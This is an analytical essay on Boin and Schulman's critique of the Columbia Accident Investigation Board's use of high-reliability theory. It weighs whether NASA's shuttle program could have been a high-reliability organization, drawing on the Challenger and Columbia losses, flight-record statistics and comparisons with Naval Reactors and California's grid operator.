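# Boin and Schulman on NASA and the limits of high-reliability theory

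## High-reliability theory and how the Columbia board used it

In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (2008), Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman argued that the board investigating the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had misread the research on high-reliability organizations and so judged NASA by the wrong standard. They wrote that NASA had never been, and could not be, a high-reliability organization in human spaceflight.

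A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs a hazardous technology for long periods with almost none of the catastrophic failures one would expect. High-reliability theory is the research, begun at Berkeley in the 1980s, on how such organizations avoid catastrophe.

Columbia broke up over Texas on the morning of February 1, 2003, on its way to a landing in Florida, killing all seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had written a book on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger and later joined the investigators' staff, summarizes the accident in *NASA Revisited* (2006). Sixteen days earlier, 81.7 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank, hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour and breached its heat protection. On reentry, superheated gas entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure. NASA knew about the strike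 while Columbia was still in orbit, but its managers decided it did not endanger the flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 13 people led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, published its *Report Volume I* in August 2003. The Board wrote that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam. To support this claim, it needed an account of what a sound organization looks like, and it took much of that account from high-reliability researchers at Berkeley.

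### The Berkeley studies

Roberts, one of the founders of high-reliability research, describes its origins in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. She, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by the psychologist Karl Weick, were struck by how many disasters of the time seemed to have organizational causes, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. They decided to study organizations that might have been expected to have disasters but had not, rather than the disasters themselves. They chose the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The work began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations felt that they faced the same challenges. The researchers then relied mostly on intensive case studies, because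 they thought questionnaires were of little use when nobody yet knew what to ask. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) judged that flight operations at sea came closest to the "edge of the envelope" of all the operations they observed, with the least stable surroundings and the sharpest conflict between safety and efficiency.

The group chose its cases because they were successes. Bourrier (2011) reports in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the researchers decided in advance which organizations were HROs, never meant to test a large sample, and never counted NASA as an HRO. Roberts concedes that most work in the field still selects its cases this way. This is a real limitation, because studying only organizations that avoided disaster can show what they have in common, but not whether organizations that failed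 had the same features. The original researchers were modest about their findings, though. According to Bourrier, they had no interest in giving recommendations and left managers and regulators to decide whether to use the findings.

The Berkeley group also applied the label "high-reliability organization" more strictly than many later writers. Bourrier complains that people now use it for any organization whose work endangers the public, though it first applied only where society demanded failure-free operation. Rochlin drew up six criteria in 1993, which Roberts reproduces. Among these criteria, the organization must stay reliable or lose its permission to operate, and it must also maintain a high level of service. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity (a point Rochlin credits to Schulman, a member of the Berkeley group). It must manage a complex technology in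 real time, and outsiders notice and criticize any slip almost at once.

The remaining criterion comes from La Porte and Paula Consolini's 1991 article, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. Most organizations get better at their main task by trial and error, but an HRO is reluctant to learn its central operations this way because it fears that the first error will leave no chance for another trial. A reactor crew, for example, cannot find out where the limits are by exceeding them. HROs learn instead from near misses, simulations and other people's accidents. The group knew it was contradicting a respectable view, since the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued that trial and error was the best way to manage risk.

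What the successful organizations had in common, Boin and van Eeten (2013), in *The Resilient Organization*, set out as five features:

- technical competence of a high order at every level;
- a clear awareness of the core events that must never happen;
- elaborate procedures and practices, revised over time, for keeping those events from happening;
- a formal structure of roles and reporting lines that people can convert, in an emergency, into decentralized problem-solving by teams;
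- a "culture of reliability" that spreads care, attentiveness, respect for procedure and a personal sense of responsibility for safety.

The second feature concerns what the literature calls precluded events, which are failures that an organization believes must never happen, even if preventing them sets back its other goals. An example is a release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant. Power cuts don't qualify, because the utility expects some and concentrates on restoring supply quickly. The fourth and least intuitive feature is that decisions follow rank on a routine day but move to whoever knows most about the problem when the tempo rises or something goes wrong. Boin and van Eeten add that an HRO reorganizes itself in this way at even a faint sign of danger, but admit that very little is known about how this happens.

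Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned the findings into five principles that managers could apply: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise.

### Normal accident theory

The best-known opposing view was already in print when the Berkeley group began. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will sometimes fail catastrophically however well people run them. These technologies are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads faster than anyone can step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because their design makes them likely sooner or later. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest.

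Scott Sagan, in a 1993 book on nuclear weapons safety, presented the two theories as rivals and called one optimistic and the other pessimistic. La Porte disagreed and described his group's work as a follow-up to Perrow's. Perrow rejected that description and suspected the Berkeley researchers of having grown too close to the people they studied. As Bourrier points out, the two sides also used different evidence. Perrow and Sagan relied on documents written after the event, while the Berkeley group watched people at work. Neither kind of evidence could have settled the dispute, because accident files tend to leave out the occasions when the defenses held, and an observer on an uneventful day cannot easily tell skill from luck.

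In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticize both schools for using narrow definitions and ambiguous concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. The last criticism is the most serious. A part is reliable if it meets its specification every time, but a system made entirely of reliable parts can still kill people if the specification is wrong or the parts combine badly.

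### The yardstick

The Board used both theories in chapter 7 of its report, on the organizational causes of the accident. It had consulted Weick, Roberts and Vaughan, and Nancy Leveson took part in a forum it held on safety programs. The Board summarized high-reliability theory a little strangely, as a model that works "from the bottom up", so that highly reliable components add up to a reliable and safe system. Roberts, by contrast, insists that HROs do not get their results purely from mechanistic control or redundancy, and attributes much of their success to a shared alertness to what people may be missing. The Board's version sounds more like the confusion that Leveson and colleagues describe.

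The Board took six traits from the two theories to use as a "yardstick" for the shuttle program: commitment to a safety culture, the ability to work in both centralized and decentralized ways, good communication, avoidance of oversimplification, wariness of past success, and redundancy. The program fell short on all six. Its safety culture had become "reactive, complacent, and dominated by unjustified optimism". Over 22 years, its managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. The program had also cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half.

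The Board called the second trait the hallmark of an HRO, and it matches the fourth feature on Boin and van Eeten's list. The verdict on this trait was more mixed. The program had rules for every contingency its planners could imagine and a well-regarded process for solving problems the rules did not cover. But the engineers assessing the foam damage worked under a "fuzzy" charter and had little direct connection to the managers who would decide how to respond.

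The Board wrote that neither theory was "entirely appropriate for understanding this accident", but it called high-reliability theory "extremely useful in describing the culture that should exist" in human spaceflight. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns what caused the accident and the second concerns what NASA should aim for. Boin and Schulman object to the second.

The Board preferred high-reliability theory as a guide to culture because it thought the shuttle program should not treat accidents as inevitable. People who do, it wrote, may accept risks they could have prevented. That gives managers a reason not to believe accidents are inevitable, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. A page later, the Board itself granted that organizations handling high-risk technology cannot stay free of accidents indefinitely. It was also divided on redundancy, which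 it counted among its six traits before following Perrow's side and warning NASA not to trust it blindly.

Some of this unevenness probably comes from how the chapter was written. Vaughan recalls that several people wrote separate sections, that the assembled draft was long and unwieldy, and that it was in disarray 11 days before printing. A different Board member then took over the writing. Vaughan still thought the result was a skillful analysis, though it had lost the causal link between NASA's organization and its ineffective safety system. It would be unwise to rely heavily on any single phrase in the chapter.

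### Three organizations to learn from

The Board also compared NASA with three programs that, in its words, had striven for accident-free performance and "by and large, achieved it". The Berkeley researchers had not done fieldwork at any of the three.

Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy program for nuclear propulsion, had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. The Board attributed this record to habits as much as to design. The director serves at least eight years, the program records the reasoning behind every technical requirement, and when nobody dissents, managers have to raise objections. Since 1996 the program had taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of the Challenger accident. The Board found that NASA had not used any of its own past accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

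The Navy started SUBSAFE, its program for preventing and surviving flooding in submarines, two months after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. The program allows few exceptions to its requirements, and a separate organization checks that program managers comply. NASA, by contrast, listed 4,222 shuttle items whose failure would destroy the orbiter and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36 percent of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

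The third was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded center that independently verifies that Air Force rockets are ready for launch, without being bound by a schedule or budget. The Board credited it with a failure rate of 2.9 percent for expendable rockets, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector.

The reactor record is extraordinary, but it comes from far more operating experience than the shuttle program had, with about three years in orbit in total. The launch figures may show that independent checking helps, though the comparison does not control for differences between the rockets. But a failure rate of 2.9 percent, or about one in 34 launches, is not near-perfect reliability, and it is higher than the rate for the shuttle, which had two losses in well over a hundred flights. Losing a satellite is less serious than losing a crew, but the Aerospace Corporation's rockets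 would still be a doubtful example of high reliability by the definition at the start of this section. Yet the Board named the corporation, along with the two Navy programs, as an organization that had invested in independent checks "to become highly reliable".

The three did share a separation of powers. The people who set technical requirements and decided on exceptions to them did not also have to worry about cost and schedule. In the shuttle program, a single management was responsible for all of these. The Board considered recommending better procedures, but thought this too limited. It also considered grounding the shuttle, but did not want to. Instead, it recommended a structural change, an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would own the technical standards, have sole power to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each launch was ready. NASA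 headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost.

This advice predated the Board's interest in organizational theory. The commission on the Challenger accident had asked for an independent safety office in 1986. NASA created one, but safety staff still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to oversee, and in 1990 the General Accounting Office concluded that the agency still had no "independent and effective safety organization". So the case for the new authority does not depend on whether NASA should be judged by the standard of HROs. Even if Boin and Schulman are right that NASA was never going to resemble Naval Reactors, it was a bad idea to let the shuttle program grant its own waivers.

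## Why Boin and Schulman say NASA could not be a high-reliability organization

Boin and Schulman claim that NASA never was an HRO in human spaceflight and make the much stronger claim that it could not have been one. An organization that falls short of a standard can try harder to meet it, as the Board wanted NASA to do. But if the standard is out of reach, trying harder may waste effort or leave managers believing they have met it.

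The reconstruction below draws on the article's abstract and on later work by Boin, Schulman and other researchers. The steps marked as Boin and Schulman's own appear in the abstract.

1. High-reliability researchers described a few unusual organizations and did not set a standard for all hazardous ones. (Supplied from HRO research.)
2. HROs run mature technology that they understand well. (Supplied from HRO research, including Schulman's later work.)
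3. The shuttle was experimental, so each flight was partly a test. (Supplied from Boin's later work and from research on the accidents.)
4. HROs put the prevention of precluded events above their other goals. (Supplied from HRO research, including Schulman's later work.)
5. NASA had to weigh safety against cost and schedule. (Supplied from research on the accidents.)
6. NASA therefore never was an HRO in human spaceflight, and could not be one. (The authors' own.)
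7. The Board therefore misread and misapplied the research when it made the HRO its benchmark. (The authors' own.)
8. Organizations like NASA need a different framework, which treats them as reliability-seeking organizations. (The authors' own.)

### A description turned into a standard

In an essay on how HROs manage error, Schulman (2021) kept to the Berkeley group's modesty about its findings and warned against extending his account beyond the HROs' "highly specialized domain". He wrote that most public agencies and companies work with conflicting goals, unsettled technologies and ambiguous standards of performance.

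High-reliability organizations (HROs) follow practices that almost any organization can try to adopt, such as open communication and wariness of past success. They also work under conditions that managers mostly inherit, such as a mature technology, a steady budget and a public that will put up with shutdowns. The six traits the Board used to judge NASA are practices. The claim that NASA *could not* be an HRO has to rest on conditions, because nothing about spaceflight prevents managers from listening to their engineers.

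Leveson and colleagues, who are not part of the HRO school, make a similar distinction. They argue that the organizations in the HRO literature owe their safety records partly to distinctive features that make their practices "difficult or impossible to apply" elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about how many of the high-reliability practices NASA had. Boin and van Eeten say it had many, but not all, of the right characteristics. Casler (2014), in *Revisiting NASA as a High Reliability Organization*, compared the agency with a ten-dimension model and found that it matched only in the complexity and risk of its operations. If NASA had most of the practices and still lost two crews, the practices were not enough, which strengthens Boin and Schulman's case. If Casler is right, missing practices might explain the losses, and the Board's advice looks better.

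### Well-understood technology

La Porte and Consolini wrote in 1991 that HROs make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Leveson and colleagues object that few high-risk organizations have such knowledge. They wrote in 2009 that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, partly because attempts to modernize it had failed. Aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, and the Navy had been slow to introduce improvements such as the angled flight deck.

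Schulman is equally definite that HROs "are not experimental or R&D organizations". He explains that long experience gives their staff an agreed idea of what counts as an error and helps them recognize when conditions are unfamiliar. Operators at a nuclear plant who find that they are "operating outside of analysis" can shut down the reactor without having to show that anything is wrong.

NASA could hardly have followed this rule. In her contribution to *NASA Cultures* (2006), Vaughan writes that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was experimental. Design changes and unpredictable flight conditions produced anomalies in many parts on every mission. An organization that stopped whenever it met something unstudied would have grounded the shuttle after almost every flight. The reactor operators' rule also depends on having a safe state to retreat to. NASA could hold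 a shuttle on the launch pad, and often did, but a crew in orbit could get home only through reentry.

Boin and van Eeten observe that engineers can never prove an experimental spacecraft safe and, if allowed, will go on testing it forever. Someone has to decide when to fly. Schulman adds that people often judge research and development organizations by their eventual success, despite many earlier failures, whereas an HRO is only as successful as "the first failure" it may have in the future. Both standards applied to the shuttle program, because it was still learning how its vehicle behaved while carrying people who could not survive a serious mistake.

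The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed about the technology, listing "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organizational causes of the accident. In a later chapter of its report, *Implications for the Future of Human Space Flight*, the board wrote that all human spaceflight "must be viewed as a developmental activity" and that the shuttle was not comparable to civil or military air transport. Yet it recommended a theory that researchers had developed partly by watching air traffic controllers and carrier flight decks.

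People running a test program need to worry about small anomalies at least as much as people running an airline do, so it makes sense for the Board to recommend an HRO's attitudes to NASA without expecting it to match an HRO's safety record. But the Board did not make this distinction clearly, and it compared NASA with Naval Reactors, citing the latter's accident-free record.

A developmental technology could also mature. *Policy and Organizational Change in the Federal Aviation Administration* (2012) is a 97-year case study of how HRO characteristics emerged in American air traffic control. Nobody would have called air traffic control an HRO in the 1930s, when, as Roberts recounts, controllers tracked aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link to the pilots. The Board seems to have left room for similar progress at NASA when it wrote in its opening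 chapter that operating the shuttle safely had exceeded the agency's organizational capabilities "as they existed". Boin and Schulman's "could not" is therefore more convincing as a claim about NASA with the shuttle it had, flying as rarely as it did, than as a claim about human spaceflight for all time.

### Precluded events

Many organizations say they want no catastrophes, but HROs, according to Schulman, try to prevent certain events "deterministically (not simply probabilistically)". A probability describes what to expect over many trials or years, so two "hundred-year" floods in successive years might be bad luck and would not refute the estimate. A manager who accepts that reasoning has no basis for promising that an event will not happen this year.

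HROs try to keep such a promise by working backward from the event to the errors that could lead to it, and then to the conditions that make those errors more likely. Some of these conditions are physical, such as excessive temperatures or the loss of backup equipment. Others are organizational, such as overloaded operators, a noisy control room or a breakdown of trust between departments. Managers try to avoid these conditions altogether, even when an accident still seems unlikely.

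This is expensive, and Schulman thinks HROs can afford it because the public dreads the events they try to prevent. That dread threatens an organization, but it also brings money, strict regulation and permission to stop work. Many HROs can, with their regulators' support, temporarily suspend service when conditions become unsafe.

NASA dreaded the loss of a crew, and Boin and van Eeten point out that many of its engineers knew the astronauts personally. But NASA was still willing to risk such a loss. When engineers could not eliminate a hazard before launch, NASA asked whether it was an "acceptable risk", and the shuttle flew if they could justify calling it one. After the Columbia accident, the astronaut John Young said that NASA and the nation should accept a failure rate of one in 57 flights because exploration was worth it, according to ISHN's *Perceptions clash on NASA's safety culture*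 (2004). That view is defensible, but it is incompatible with treating the loss of a shuttle as a precluded event.

The Board described the same pressure on managers. It wrote that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressures, while a NASA program manager had to "juggle cost, schedule, and safety considerations". Leveson and colleagues report that before the Columbia accident, shuttle employees received screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station, whatever their managers were saying about safety.

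However, the introduction to *NASA Cultures* summarizes La Porte as warning that HROs must not become overly obsessed with safety and must strive equally for production. NASA would likewise have failed if the shuttle had never launched. Putting safety first therefore does not fully distinguish HROs from NASA. A nuclear utility can close a plant for a week and reopen it with the problem fixed. NASA could postpone a launch, but every launch it eventually made still carried a substantial risk that nobody knew how to remove.

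The premise that NASA had competing goals supports the claim that it never was a high-reliability organization better than the claim that it could not be one, because Congress and the White House could have given it more money and fewer deadlines. The state of the technology makes the stronger claim plausible, since no budget would have quickly made the shuttle a familiar machine.

### Counting flights

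Roberts once proposed that an organization is an HRO if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The shuttle was far from that record. When Columbia broke up, the shuttle had made 113 flights and NASA had lost two orbiters, or about one in every 57 flights. This comparison is only an illustration and is not part of Boin and Schulman's argument as the abstract presents it.

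The 17 years between Challenger and Columbia were weak evidence that the shuttle had become safe. If every flight had carried the same independent 1-in-57 chance of loss, the chance of completing all 87 flights between the two accidents would still have been (56/57)^87, or about 21 percent.

The record before Challenger was even less informative. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the very low ones. NASA had completed 24 flights before it lost Challenger. That record had about a 79 percent chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 100, and was almost certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000. NASA therefore could not tell from its successes which estimate was right, even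 though the two differed by a factor of a thousand.

NASA would have needed about 30,000 shuttle flights without a loss to show with 95 percent confidence that the loss rate was below 1 in 10,000, because (9,999/10,000)^n falls to 5 percent when n is about 30,000. At the shuttle's average of about five flights a year, this would have taken nearly 6,000 years.

The calculation is crude, because the flights were not identical and NASA redesigned the solid rocket boosters after Challenger. But redesign makes it harder to learn from the record, because earlier flights are then weaker evidence about later ones. The result also depends on the unit counted. By the same method, Naval Reactors' 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident show only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. Its record looks longer if one counts every maneuver or every watch, and Roberts's test does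 not specify which unit to use. Even so, NASA could not have demonstrated an HRO's record within the shuttle's working life by any reasonable count of missions. The shuttle might have been safer than its record showed, but nobody could have known that from the record.

### The reliability-seeking organization

Boin and Schulman propose assessing NASA as a reliability-seeking organization, one that strives for reliability but cannot meet the conditions for being an HRO. A reviewer who uses the HRO as a benchmark asks how closely an organization resembles a nuclear plant or a carrier deck. Under Boin and Schulman's approach, the reviewer would presumably ask how well the organization copes without their advantages, for instance whether it finds out what it does not know and whether it can tell a reasonable risk from a careless one.

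The abstract mentions the framework but doesn't list its criteria. Jones cites the article when discussing how NASA lost the ability to recognize and repair threats that looked obvious in hindsight. This suggests that recognizing and repairing threats matters in the framework, and that an organization can get worse at both without ever having been a high-reliability organization.

How this standard would work in practice remains unclear. Almost every hazardous organization says it seeks reliability, so a useful framework has to separate those that seriously pursue it from those that only talk about it. It should also indicate how many losses are too many, since an organization could otherwise excuse any accident by pointing to its difficult technology. In his 2021 essay, Schulman still left to future research the question of how to distinguish failures caused by preventable errors from those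 caused by unrealistic objectives, which is close to what a board investigating a lost shuttle most needs to determine.

The term "reliability-seeking" has not had a fixed meaning either. Roberts uses "high reliability or reliability seeking" for organizations that meet Rochlin's six criteria, and seems to treat the two as one category. Hoyle (2018), in *ORCHSE Book Review*, describes Schulman and the policy researcher Emery Roe as writing about safety regulators for "reliability-seeking organizations and sectors", which seems broader still. Boin and Schulman need a clearer boundary than either usage provides, because their argument depends on NASA falling outside the high-reliability category.

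### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, which the Board compared with NASA, is a good counterexample to the claim that HROs do not do research and development. It is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants from research and design through construction, testing and operation to disposal. If it counts as an HRO, then an organization can develop new technology and still be one. NASA evidently thought it could learn from the program, since it made several visits as part of a benchmarking exchange that had begun before the Columbia accident (NASA, 2003).

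The best reply is that Naval Reactors, unlike NASA, can separate development from operation. Its engineers can test a reactor design on land before a crew depends on it, and the fleet then runs the plant within limits set by an independent division of the program. NASA could test parts of the shuttle on the ground, but could test the whole vehicle under real conditions only by flying it with people aboard. Naval Reactors also had a long series of ships to learn from.

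This reply works, but it changes the premise. Schulman's statement that HROs are not research organizations is too broad if Naval Reactors is an HRO. A better claim is that HROs do not discover the limits of their technology while lives depend on it. Whether an organization can meet that standard depends on what it can test in advance, not on whether it employs researchers.

### Units and whole organizations

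Another difficulty is that the Berkeley group studied subunits rather than whole organizations. Roberts acknowledges that these subunits were not necessarily representative of the organizations around them. Flight operations are only part of the work on a carrier, whose crew must also navigate, handle weapons, and house and feed 6,000 people. It may therefore be unfair to compare a carrier's flight deck with all of NASA. Some part of NASA, perhaps the problem-solving process that the Board praised, might do well on the same test.

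Boin and Schulman can reply that they confined their claim to human spaceflight, where the relevant unit includes everyone whose mistakes can kill a crew, including the contractors who build the parts, the engineers who assess the damage and the managers who decide whether to launch. Even an excellent control room cannot make up for a fault that others have let through. Roberts herself worries that her group may have solved "the wrong problem precisely" by studying subunits.

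The objection weakens the Board's argument at least as much, because the Board took traits from research on small units and applied them to a sprawling program. Even if the objection holds, a unit could be highly reliable inside an organization that isn't.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism, that high-reliability theory confuses reliability with safety. If they are right, it matters less whether NASA was an HRO. Their clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers had expected. The onboard software followed its specification, took the signal to mean that the craft had landed, and shut down the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs, software and engines had all performed as specified, but the designers had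 not accounted for how they would interact.

The same confusion can mislead people about entire plants. Leveson and colleagues note that reactors of the Chernobyl design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. In a separate paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson conclude that HRO researchers' findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

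Schulman can fairly answer that reliability, in his version of the theory, means an organization's success in preventing particular catastrophes, which is much closer to safety than a valve's reliability is. He also reports that staff in HROs routinely ask what they have left out and which of their assumptions might be wrong, which are the right questions for catching a fault like the lander's. But people can work backward only from events they have thought of, and interactions are hardest to foresee in a new machine. On this point the criticism supports Boin and Schulman's conclusion about NASA, even though it weakens the case for the HRO as an ideal.

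Schulman's own essay raises a harder problem for their case. He writes that deep uncertainty very seldom causes major infrastructure accidents. They usually result from something that people knew, or should have known, but that did not reach the right person or that managers disregarded. Jones applies a similar distinction to NASA. He writes that nobody had predicted the problems that led to the Apollo 1 fire and the Apollo 13 explosion, but that NASA had observed and ignored the problems behind Challenger and Columbia. If Jones is right, the shuttle's immaturity explains why NASA could not have promised a near-perfect record, but not why the Challenger and Columbia crews died.

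## What the two shuttle losses show about NASA's safety process

NASA's engineers had spent years studying the faults that later destroyed Challenger and Columbia, and its managers had repeatedly cleared the shuttle to fly with them. Any explanation of the accidents has to account for why a demanding safety process repeatedly led to the wrong decision.

### How NASA cleared a shuttle to fly

Before NASA classed a remaining hazard as an acceptable risk, engineers from the agency and its contractors had to supply an "engineering rationale", an argument from tests and calculations that the shuttle could fly despite the hazard. If the argument did not hold up, NASA delayed the launch. After each landing, NASA listed any departures from what the design predicted, called anomalies. Engineers had to deal with each one, or "close" it, before the next flight.

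The flight readiness review carried these judgments up to senior managers, who could not examine every risk themselves. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, describes four levels of review, starting a month or two before launch. Engineers from Morton Thiokol, the company that built the solid rocket boosters, first defended their risk assessment to engineers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. At each later level, more people with different expertise criticized the assessment, and 150 people took part in the fourth level.

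The engineers fixed each problem reviewers raised before the assessment moved up to the next level, so every round of criticism added evidence for the original conclusion. According to Vaughan, the reviews often created extra work but rarely delayed a launch over a technical problem. Reviewers can find many gaps in an argument this way and still not question its first assumption.

### The O-rings

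Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters against hot gas. Each joint had a primary O-ring and a backup. Engineers had doubts about the seals in the mid-1970s, before any shuttle had flown. After years of tests, Marshall and Thiokol agreed unanimously that the joint did not perform as designed but was an acceptable risk. NASA was the stricter party at this stage. Boin and van Eeten quote a Thiokol engineer who complained that Marshall kept piling one worst case on top of another.

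The first flight, in April 1981, left the O-rings undamaged. Later that year, engineers found that hot gas had eroded 0.053 inches (about 1.3 millimeters) of a primary O-ring. They identified a cause, tested a remedy and saw no erosion on the next flight, so they believed they had solved the problem. When new damage appeared, they repeated these steps.

Vaughan considers the 1981 decision the critical one, because the engineers had expected no damage and then accepted some. Further tests supported their belief that the secondary O-ring would hold if the primary one failed, and over the next few years they accepted more and more damage. She calls this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of anomalies as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Each decision followed from the one before and looked routine at the time, and nobody had to break a rule or hide a danger.

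The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers objected to flying in the cold forecast for the next morning. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the objection by telephone. They wanted a decision before 12:30 a.m., when the ground crew would start fueling, because draining a filled tank was expensive. In their hurry, the engineers never went through all their charts together. They advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, which had suffered the worst O-ring damage. But some of their charts contradicted this limit, and one engineer later recalled noticing during the presentation that a colleague had overlooked a recent problem in warm conditions. Marshall's managers attacked the analysis. They would have had to defend it to their superiors, and a 53-degree limit would have delayed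 many later launches.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Boin and van Eeten write that Thiokol's engineers recognized their mistakes and voted to launch, although they were still worried. Vaughan writes that the people at Thiokol left the line to talk privately, and four managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When the call resumed, Marshall's managers asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. The people in Alabama and Florida did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers were unaware that many people at the other sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

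Vaughan's version is better founded, since she worked from more than 9,000 pages of interviews in the National Archives, and Boin and van Eeten rely heavily on her earlier book. In her version, both rank and NASA's standards of evidence helped settle the matter. If the engineers had changed their vote, one could say that their argument failed on those standards alone.

### The foam strikes

Engineers regarded foam loss as dangerous in the shuttle's early years, but after more than a hundred flights they thought they understood it. On the second day of Columbia's last flight, film of the launch showed the foam strike, and engineers on a Debris Assessment Team began to study whether it endangered the crew. A specialist whom managers trusted wrote in an email that the strike "should not be a problem". Boeing estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, and the results gave no cause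 for alarm. Boin and van Eeten note that the Board later found Crater unsuitable for this analysis and the engineers who ran it underqualified.

On the ninth day, the team reported that its analysis, "limited as it was", did not show a danger to the flight. This did not establish that the flight was safe, and the team's presentation listed many uncertainties. Those uncertainties were lost in that single briefing. Two days later, a senior engineer wrote to colleagues that they had left the shuttle manager believing they could rule out a danger "with finality".

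Boin and Schulman trace both losses to the same weakness in NASA's safety process, which could not act on doubts from respected engineers who lacked data to support them. This explains much of the Challenger teleconference, where the engineers were right to worry but had poor charts to support their case.

It explains Columbia less well. There, the doubters lacked evidence partly because their managers declined to collect it. Engineers made several requests for satellite pictures of the damage, and Vaughan reports that the mission manager turned them down. Some requests had not gone through the proper channels, and the pictures would have taken time and delayed the next launch.

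In practice, people at NASA needed data to interrupt a flight but not to let it continue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had decided the foam strike was a maintenance problem "long before any analysis had begun". They had also convinced themselves, without study, that nothing could be done for a damaged shuttle.

### The comparison with California's grid operator

Boin and van Eeten developed their explanation by comparing NASA with the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. They asked whether each organization had the five features of HROs and how it coped with an emerging crisis. They drew on long-term research by Roe and Schulman for the grid operator and largely on Vaughan's work for NASA.

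The grid operator had all five features, and NASA had most of them. The doubtful one was the ability to turn a formal hierarchy into problem-solving teams. NASA did this when an explosion crippled Apollo 13, but may have lost the ability by the time of the shuttle accidents.

California's electricity market was supposed to arrange almost all supply in advance, leaving roughly the last one percent for real time. During the crisis of 2000–2001, generating companies held back capacity to raise prices. Grid operators then had to arrange about 10,000 of the 40,000 megawatts of peak demand in real time. They brought analysts into the control room and adapted planning models to show the immediate effect of each option. They also told generating companies, off the record and illegally, how close the grid was to collapse. Blackouts stayed at about the level of previous years.

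Boin and van Eeten conclude that an organization needs both good safety procedures and the ability to improvise when those procedures no longer fit. They concede that two cases cannot establish a general rule, and that these two differed in their hazards, the consequences of failure and political oversight. Unlike NASA, the grid operator could cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, and its staff could quickly see whether a measure was working.

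The grid operators attributed part of their success to luck. Their reserves fell to 1.5 percent or less on 38 occasions, though the required minimum was 7 percent. If the grid had collapsed on one of those occasions, investigators could easily have described an organization that had grown used to violating its own limits.

It is also unclear whether NASA needed more improvisation. The Board's list of causes for the Columbia accident included an informal chain of command and decision-making that "operated outside the organization's rules". Shuttle managers were stricter about procedure when engineers wanted pictures than they were elsewhere.

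### Rival explanations

Boin and Fischbacher-Smith (2011), in *The Importance of Failure Theories in Assessing Crisis Management*, charge that the Board used theory selectively and with the benefit of hindsight. The charge has some force, because the Board knew how the flight had ended before it read any emails. But some of its evidence predates the Columbia accident, so hindsight about the accident cannot have shaped it. In 1999, after several close calls, an independent team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk. Still, the danger was not obvious to every qualified observer. In 1996, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the outside body that Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, reviewed the transfer of shuttle work to a single contractor and found no unacceptable new risks.

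The Board's explanation is that NASA's safety culture had eroded as independent checks disappeared. One official at the Johnson Space Center held overlapping safety posts for the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters, so he had to independently assess his own activities. This explanation fits Columbia better than Challenger, because much of the outsourcing and loss of expertise that the Board describes happened in the 1990s. The safety staff's financial dependence on the programs they oversaw is a more plausible explanation for both losses because it predates them.

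Normalization of deviance also fits both losses. Its weakness as an explanation is that every program with a new vehicle accepts some anomalies, so the same pattern should also appear in successful programs. To see what set NASA apart, Vaughan compared it with air traffic control, which also works to tight schedules and has long been short of money. She observed and interviewed controllers at four Boston-area facilities during several periods between 2000 and 2017.

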